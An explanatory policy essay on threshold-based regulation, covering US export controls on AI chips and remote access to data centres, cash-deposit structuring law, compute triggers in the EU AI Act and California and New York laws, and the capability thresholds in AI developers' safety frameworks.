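BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer, even when the published rules do not require one. It sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022 and sent another about the H20 in April 2025.

A letter works best when officials know exactly what the general rule has missed. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had found one of its chips in a processor from Huawei, a Chinese company subject to strict US controls. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In November the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Writing a general rule would have taken much longer, and a customer could have ordered more chips in the meantime.

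The letter did not bind TSMC's competitors. A customer that loses one supplier can go to another until officials write to that company as well. Letters also put a burden on the recipient that its rivals may not share. Other companies have to infer the government's concerns from securities filings and press reports. Once a letter states a limit, its recipient can design a product that stays below it before anyone else does, as Nvidia did with the A800.

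In Kaplow's terms, a letter is closer to a standard than to a rule, because officials decide after seeing the product. If a regulator sent letters often, its published limits would be almost useless as guidance.

### A presumption of control at the chip factory

The TSMC case exposed a weakness in every specification limit. A factory receives a pattern to print on silicon and may have to rely on the customer's word for what the finished chip will do. If the customer understates the chip's performance, the factory may misclassify it and ship it without a licence.

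In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) required factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a process at about 16 nanometres or below was in 3A090.a and meant for data centres, unless they had grounds to conclude otherwise. One ground was that BIS had approved the designer or the designer had authorised status. Another was that the factory, or an approved packaging company, confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

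A factory can estimate the transistor count from the area of the silicon and the density of its own process, without relying on the customer, so the count is much harder to falsify than TPP. It is a rougher proxy for computing speed, but a workable one, since the A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. The count covers everything in the package, so a designer gains nothing by splitting the chip into several dies and joining them.

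The BIS limit also has scheduled increases, unlike the encryption controls of the 1990s. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, it rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Ordinary chips gain transistors with every generation, so without these increases the presumption would apply to more and more of them.

Designers of harmless chips bear most of the burden. A small company that wants a large chip for networking equipment has to win approval or find a factory willing to collect the evidence, while an established American designer can carry on as before. A designer could also stay under the limit of 30 billion transistors and sell more chips, each on its own board, much as chips below the TPP floor of 1,600 could be used to avoid the density limit. The presumption also has little effect on factories inside China.

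The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrowed the options for factories whose customers are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. BIS had become less concerned with the chip's specifications and more with the identity of the company ordering it, a shift similar to the one in the encryption controls in 2000.

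### Adding up the computing power in a data centre

None of these tools stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A company in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that Nvidia could not send to China and let Chinese customers use them from Beijing.

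The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The control also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. BIS decides applications case by case.

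Morrison Foerster and Wiley both give the threshold as an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. It takes about 758 H200s, with a TPP of about 15,830 each, or 334 of Nvidia's B200s, at about 36,000 each, to reach that limit. Nvidia sells the B200 generation in racks of 72, each with a total TPP of about 2.6 million, so an operator could offer Chinese customers at most four racks. Because the rule counts total TPP, it allows the same amount of computing power however fast individual chips become.

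Computing power on this scale is still useful. With 757 H200s, a company could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about five months at the same efficiency. The threshold is based on how fast the chips can work, not how long a customer can use them, so the company could do the run twice in a year. That is far too few chips for a developer who needs results in weeks, but a developer who can wait loses much less.

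#### How an operator might stay below the threshold

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its business, for example by offering Chinese customers 750 H200s in each of four data centres, or 3,000 in all. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

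The clause makes it hard to avoid the new rule by splitting the training of one model across separate sites. The chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and the network they use for this also links the sites legally. The new rule applies however far apart the chips are, whereas the supercomputer control counts only the chips within a certain volume, so an operator can avoid it by moving them apart.

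Answering users' questions is easier to divide. A company can put a complete copy of its model in each of ten data centres, and the copies never need to communicate. If the operator sends each user to a fixed site, it may have no linked data centres. Sending users to whichever site is least busy would balance the workload across the sites, which is one of the signs of a link. If the definition requires all three features, an operator might escape it by giving up only the one it values least, as Nvidia did with the 2022 chip rule by slowing the link between chips.

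Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice and also the first step in designing a data centre to stay below the threshold. The firm suggests that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and on how the aggregation works, so both may change.

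A Chinese company could also rent from several unrelated operators, none of which can see the others' contracts. The control depends on what an exporter or operator knows, and an honest operator with 700 H200s would have little reason to suspect that its customer had rented 700 more elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security tries to limit such ignorance by requiring exporters, factories and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It is also unclear whether an operator may count each customer separately, because the Bureau's explanation of the rule sometimes refers to computing power for "an entity" and sometimes for "companies". If so, an operator could serve any number of Chinese companies with 750 H200s each.

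The rule still applies to the chips after the first sale. If a data centre starts with European customers and later exceeds the permitted amount for Chinese customers, its owner or operator must apply for a licence at that point. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports.

#### Exemptions and early effects

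BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social network, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. The exemption brings back the weakness of the purpose test, since an operator could also use the chips that rank videos to train a language model. An outsider would need the operator's records, or monitoring inside the data centre, to tell how the chips were being used.

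The control also covers only non-memory chips in 3A090 and the computers and related items that contain them. It would not cover a data centre built entirely from RTX Pro 5500s, however large, as long as the card remains outside 3A090. A Chinese company that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia therefore has a stronger reason to order workstation cards at home. The larger order figures appeared as the rule approached and took effect, but Nvidia's shortage could also explain the growth.

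The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to align controls on remote use with those on shipments. The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for companies with American headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. The licences are aimed at smuggling, which an aggregate limit on honest operators cannot stop. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China.

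SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is a cost to American suppliers and their customers, though some of the delayed business may return once operators have licences. The firm expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the rule well, since running a model is easier to divide among unlinked sites than training one.

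### Splitting cash deposits

Banks in the United States face a much older version of this problem. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to find tax evasion and money laundering. A customer with $18,000 might try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. An aggregation rule requires the bank to add up the transactions it knows one person has made in a single business day, but these two deposits fall on different days.

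Congress therefore made it a crime, known as structuring, to split transactions in order to avoid the report. Prosecutors must prove that the customer split the deposits for that purpose, but they do not have to show that the deposits fit any particular pattern. Banks must also report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect a customer has arranged to avoid the larger limit. This requirement works like a notification band, except that the bank gives the notice without the customer's knowledge.

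Intent is hard to define as well as to prove. The defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) was a gambler who owed a casino $160,000. After the casino told him it would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that a person meant to avoid the report.

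That broader offence caught people with innocent reasons. In 2013 the tax authorities seized more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who regularly made deposits of less than $10,000. He explained that his insurance did not cover larger amounts of cash in the shop, and the government eventually returned the money. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or money split to hide another crime. A row of deposits just under $10,000, like a cluster of cars just above a weight step, is good evidence that people respond to the line but weak evidence about any one of them.

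The remote-access rule takes the opposite approach to splitting and counts two linked data centres together, even if the operator linked them for convenience and had never heard of the threshold. BIS needs no evidence of motive, but it has to define a link, and an operator can design around the definition. A ban on splitting to avoid the threshold would cover every arrangement, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but it would require emails or witnesses to show why a company built four small data centres, when cheap land and electricity might explain the choice just as well.

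A ban on deliberately staying under a limit would work badly for redesigned products. A depositor who splits $18,000 to avoid a report only hides the money from the government. DJI deliberately made a drone lighter, which is what a weight limit should encourage. A law against designing for the limit would have punished DJI for making a safer product. American export law does forbid acting with intent to evade the rules, but BIS responded to the A800 by writing a new rule.

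### Which repair fits which fault

| Fault | Repair | Example | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology has overtaken the number | Move the number | Drone limits cut to 100 grams in Japan and Britain; encryption limit raised from 40 to 56 bits | It catches harmless products or soon goes out of date again |
| The number catches products that the rule was not meant for | Treat one class more leniently | US policy on slow drones under the missile regime | Other governments copy the argument for more dangerous products |
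| A product escapes by failing the cheaper of two conditions | Drop the condition that designers use to escape | Removal of interconnect bandwidth from 3A090 in 2023 | Designers can give buyers more of the property that no longer counts |
| Buyers combine many small chips | Measure speed per unit of area | Performance density | Designers waste silicon or use chips below the floor |
| The rule leaves out a property that matters | Add a limit on it | Memory bandwidth in 2026 | The new limit becomes another target |
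| Weight does not track every harm | Add a feature the product cannot lose | EU registration of drones with cameras | It covers many harmless owners |
| Firms build weaker products only for the restricted market | Tie exports to home sales | The 50 percent cap on licensed chips | It does not reach products that need no licence |
| Makers misreport performance | Require independent tests | US laboratory tests before chips go to China | Tests do not stop an honest redesign |
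| Officials learn too late about products near the limit | Require notice in a band below it | 3A090.b | Designers go below the band |
| A limit strict enough for data centres would catch gaming cards | Apply it by purpose | "Designed or marketed" for data centres | Buyers use the exempt product in data centres |
| Officials know of one product or customer that the rule misses | Write to the company | TSMC in November 2024 | Competitors are free to continue, and officials can easily reverse it |
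| A customer hides what its chip can do | Presume control at the factory | The January 2025 foundry rule | Honest small designers bear the cost |
| Users spread computing power across chips and sites | Add up the total | 12,000,000 TPP across linked data centres | Users rent at unlinked sites or choose chips that do not count |
| People split transactions in ways no definition covers | Ban splitting with intent | Cash deposits | Motive is hard to prove, and innocent people come under suspicion |

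## Setting training-compute triggers for AI models

US export rules for AI chips are based on a chip's speed, while laws on AI models are mostly based on the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of the chips used. A developer takes on extra duties above 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and above 10²⁶ in California and New York. Developers can lower the count in several ways without a proportional loss in the model's ability, and nearly all of these methods also save money or improve the product. This makes deliberate avoidance harder to recognise than it was with the H20, a chip Nvidia would not have made without the export rules.

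### Estimating the count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model in which every parameter helps to process every token, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

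Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 4 percent below 10²⁵, and training on another 0.7 trillion tokens would put the model over that limit. At 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, H100s would take about 6.7 million chip-hours to train it, or 35 days on 8,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $13.5 million.

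The formula overestimates training compute for a mixture-of-experts model if someone enters all its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations. But each token uses only 37 billion parameters, so the right figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A second method multiplies chip time by the speed the chips reached. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours at 432 trillion operations a second come to 4.3 × 10²⁴. This is about a third higher, partly because the formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. Both estimates are well below 10²⁵.

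The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 12.5 × 10²⁴. Unlike BIS's TPP, the Commission's method counts every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower the count.

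### The triggers in December 2026

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed this threshold. It can know this before training starts, because developers reserve chips in advance.

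The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safety measures have removed the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if it finds it equally capable. The European threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof, whereas a bright-line trigger applies automatically at a stated number. A much lower figure, 10²³, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives that figure as current.

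California's SB 53 sets a fixed compute threshold, covering general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the California law aims to prevent catastrophes such as an AI model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or causing $1 billion in damage.

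California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A committee of the California Assembly had added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small start-ups. New York's original act applied a test based on what a developer spent on training. The legislature replaced that test with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Spending is arguably a better guide to danger than revenue, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before it earns $500 million a year.

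| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Provider can contest; Commission can designate models below the line | Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
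| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US export control 4E091 | More than 10²⁶ | Only models with unpublished weights | BIS removed it on 19 November 2026 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the date for New York. The 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on their largest models. The export control applied to a model's weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS created it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

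### What goes into the total

The developer of the 9.6 × 10²⁴ model has to count more than its main training run. The table adds some invented but plausible items and applies the Commission's guidelines to each.

| Work | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing 200 billion tokens of private training text with a larger model | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, including text the developer discards |
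| Failed experiments and research on training methods | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the larger model that wrote the text | 45 × 10²⁴ | No |

Fine-tuning is further training on specially chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. The counted items total 10.1 × 10²⁴, so the model is over the threshold after all. If the developer published the text that the larger model wrote, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. But publishing the text would give it to competitors, so few developers would do it just to lower the total by 2 percent.

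The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Unlike a drone's owner, who can remove a heavy battery to get back under a weight limit, a developer can't reduce the compute already used to train a model. A model that finishes the main run at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP has 0.4 × 10²⁴ left for all later improvements before it reaches the 10²⁵ threshold.

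### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a company has trained a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The company includes this text in the 10 trillion tokens it uses to train a student with 50 billion parameters, which takes another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's counted total is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold, although its abilities depend partly on a training run that used 4.5 times the threshold.

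Some student models learn from the teacher's predictions for each token of existing text. If the teacher had to process all 10 trillion tokens, that alone would take 10²⁵ FLOP, and the student would be over the threshold. The guidelines don't name this method, but under them, providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests that the compute used for the teacher's predictions counts.

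*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model in ways like this can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommends that regulators account for the saving. With a full tenfold adjustment, the student in the example would count as 4 × 10²⁵. Five months after the paper was published, the Commission expressly left out the teacher's training.

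It had a practical reason to do so, though this may not have been its motive. If a teacher model's training counted, a tiny model made for a phone could be presumed a systemic risk because of the model it was distilled from. New York's original act took a middle course by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, as JD Supra reports, while California's had no such clause. The final act adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so New York has apparently dropped the distillation clause.

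If the company sells access to the teacher in Europe, it already has duties for that model, and regulators will know where the student's abilities came from. A teacher that stays inside the company is a harder case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product. Using the teacher to write the product's training text could qualify. But the Act exempts models used only for research and development before release, and a company could claim this exemption for its teacher.

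Distillation alone is not evidence that a developer is trying to avoid a compute threshold. Tramel (2026) points out that developers train a model once and then run it billions of times, so running costs outweigh training costs. A small student model costs far less to run than its teacher, so developers would distill models even if no threshold existed.

### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also train a model less and let it work longer on each question. The model may write out long reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computing per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

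*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that every one bases its trigger on training compute and none on use. California and the EU count the compute for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses to reason after training.

A free chatbot with a billion users could not afford to use a thousand times as much computing on every question, but someone who wanted help with a single attack easily could. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. A thousand times as much would occupy an H100 for eight and a half minutes at 40 percent of its maximum speed, and would cost about 28 cents at $2 an hour. The real cost would probably be several times higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text.

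The gains a model can make this way have limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times more computing, because its performance stops improving long before that point. It also reports that developers are raising these limits quickly. It suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Such training has become common since late 2024, so the lower threshold might soon be the only one that mattered.

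*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes another measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. If a thousandfold increase in running compute is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, running compute should get two-thirds of the weight of training compute. But a developer can't report how much compute people will use to run a model it hasn't yet released, and once it publishes the model's parameters, each user decides how much to use. A regulator could ask for test results with a fixed, generous amount of compute per question, but it would then be measuring ability directly and would have to wait for a finished model.

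### Better data and better methods

AI developers routinely make training more efficient, for example by removing repetitive or poor text from the training data or designing a model that learns more from each token. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, another such improvement, made its training-compute count about 18 times lower.

The Commission's counting rules favour them further by leaving out research whose only contribution is what people learn from it. A company could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to find an efficient recipe and then train the final model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the research would be difficult, because one experiment may inform a dozen later models.

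Regulators can respond by changing the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have adjusted automatically. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so a developer could not have avoided the rule by reaching that performance with less compute. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and lawmakers replaced the test with numerical thresholds for compute and cost.

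### Building on another firm's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the company changes the original significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

This test creates a second threshold that companies can stay just below. For the model at 9.6 × 10²⁴, that threshold is a third of the original compute, or 3.2 × 10²⁴. A second company that adds 3.3 × 10²⁴ becomes a provider. It must include the original training in its total, making 12.9 × 10²⁴, and notify the Commission. If it adds only 3.1 × 10²⁴, the total is 12.7 × 10²⁴, still well over 10²⁵, but the second company is not a provider under the indicative test. The first company did not make the change, and its own model stayed below 10²⁵. The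 Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since it says each case needs its own assessment.

A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a much lower limit. If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the limit is a third of 10²³. That would be almost 100 times lower in this example, so the second company has a good reason to ask the first for its figure.

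Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed a limit of 15 percent for American rules, because they found that fine-tuning measurably improves a language model's general performance at about that level. Most fine-tuning is far below either limit, typically taking less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission admits that few modifications now reach a third. Small amounts of fine-tuning can still improve a model a lot at a narrow task, so neither limit is of much use if that task is dangerous.

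Davis Polk explains that the two states add later training to the original run's total, including training applied to an earlier foundation model. New York exempts companies that only host a model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Read literally, though, the definition might cover a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations. The vetoed SB 1047 avoided this by counting only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

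Developers can also add parameters to an existing model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch. When they wrote, it was unclear whether the earlier training counted under the American order. Under the Commission's later guidelines, it counts when a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models into one. The developer still benefits, since a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁵ from scratch might need only 0.9 × 10²⁵ in total.

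### Dividing the work between companies

Dividing one training run between companies achieves little in Europe. If one firm trains a model to 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations and another continues to 11 × 10²⁴, the second has added far more than a third of the original compute and must count the total. If a firm hires a contractor to develop the model, the firm that puts it on the market under its own name is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. California and New York count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no income. Investors who don't control the developer are presumably not affiliates, however rich they are.

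These aggregation rules are based on the weights and the corporate structure, so they do not cover separate models that are used together. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, one for coding, one for chemistry and so on, and send each question to the most suitable one. As long as nobody merges the weights, each model's compute is counted separately. Developers also have good reasons to do this, since a specialist model can be smaller and cheaper to run. Together, the ten models would probably be less capable than one model trained with their combined compute, but they would be more useful than any one of them alone.

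### Looking for models just below the line

Published warnings about avoidance mostly concern incentives. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do and quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's objection that the European threshold rewards providers for getting under it without making their models safer.

Bunching just below the line would be better evidence, but detecting it requires many products and accurate measurements, and neither is available for AI models. By the end of 2024, about 20 models had crossed 10²⁵ and none had crossed 10²⁶, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Pistillo and Villalobos. That is too few to fit a curve. More models lie near the lower European figure of 10²³, but developers often don't disclose their training compute. In July 2025, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ and another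 126 that might be, so outsiders could not tell which side of the line more than a third of these models were on.

The H20's small margin was good evidence that the chip was designed to fall just below the limit, because anyone with its specifications could calculate the margin. A model reported at 4 percent below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold is much weaker evidence when the estimate may be wrong by 30 percent. Training budgets can also cluster for reasons unrelated to the threshold, such as how many chips a company owns and how many months it can spare. Analysts cannot check whether a cluster moves with the threshold, as it did for Japanese cars, because the EU has not yet changed the threshold.

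The European Commission also receives notifications from providers only about models above 10²⁵, while an analyst of bunching would mainly want to know about models at 8 or 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission's AI Office can ask for technical documentation on general-purpose models below the line, but providers of open-source models below it don't have to prepare any. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials would have to check even complete answers. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

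The first section's model suggests that any deliberate trimming of training compute should be among mid-sized developers, not the leading laboratories. Suppose complying with the extra European duties costs a developer $4 million, and every 10²⁴ FLOP of training adds $2 million to a model's profits. A developer planning to use 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP would gain about $2 million by trimming to just under 10 × 10²⁴. One planning to use 50 × 10²⁴ would lose about $80 million in profits by doing the same, so it would accept the duties.

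Commercial pressure can also raise training compute. Because running costs matter so much, many developers save money later by training a smaller model on far more text than would be the cheapest way to reach the same ability. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could instead train a larger model on less text, but would pay more each time someone used it. A shift in that direction near 10²⁵ would be suspicious, since it has no obvious commercial purpose.

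### A first filter or a false measure?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available first filter. More compute has generally produced more capable models, developers can estimate how much they will use before training, and a threshold spares small firms because they can't afford large amounts. Heim and Koessler thought officials should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to determine which safety measures a developer needs.

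Sara Hooker took the opposite view the same year in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She pointed out that many improvements that make models more capable add nothing to training compute.

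Some of the Commission's examples fit her argument. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer used 11 times as much text. Only the smaller model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, although the larger one may well be more capable. DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious case, because it rivalled leading American models in its developer's tests but was trained with roughly a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

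More recent work has confirmed much of Hooker's diagnosis but still finds compute thresholds useful as a filter. *Beyond Training* finds that the laws miss everything that happens after training, yet it recommends thresholds to identify potentially powerful models early. One reason to keep them is that regulators have limited staff. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit could not test the hundreds of models above 10²³ in depth, but collecting developers' estimates of their compute takes officials almost no work.

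A compute threshold misses efficient models, so a regulator's powers over models below the threshold matter. The Commission can designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 if it learns how capable the model is. California and New York have no such power under their definitions, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside both laws however capable it is. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

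The European threshold has also begun to cover too many models. The Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

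One reason to raise the 10²⁵ threshold is that developers spend more on training each year, so models that are no longer among the most advanced cross it. But developers also get more ability from each operation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, since a dangerous model may need fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Raising it to 10²⁶ would free the Commission from arguing with providers of mediocre models. The Commission would then have to find and designate the dangerous models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ itself, and it has few evaluators to do this.

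## Setting capability triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks

A law can use training compute to select models for closer examination, but compute cannot establish what a model can do. Developers have written their own rules about capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Nvidia designed its chips around limits written by BIS, whereas an AI developer writes its own limit, chooses the test and interprets the result.

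### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

The developer first names an ability that could cause great harm. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer then tests its models for that ability and, if a model reaches the threshold, applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold include classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers), rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls.

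OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach when it published a companion document on legal requirements in May. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) aims to address "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Its main thresholds are called critical capability levels.

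None of these phrases contains a number, so somebody has to decide what "significantly" and "sufficiently" mean. In Kaplow's terms, they are standards. A court or an official usually decides what a standard means, but here the company does. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

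### Five places to land just below the line

A developer that makes its model less capable gives up profit because customers want capable models, just as a chipmaker does when it makes a chip less powerful. But a developer can also use a weak test to lower the model's score without changing the model, which Nvidia could not do with the H20. This costs almost nothing, so a developer facing expensive safeguards could gain from a weak test however capable its model was.

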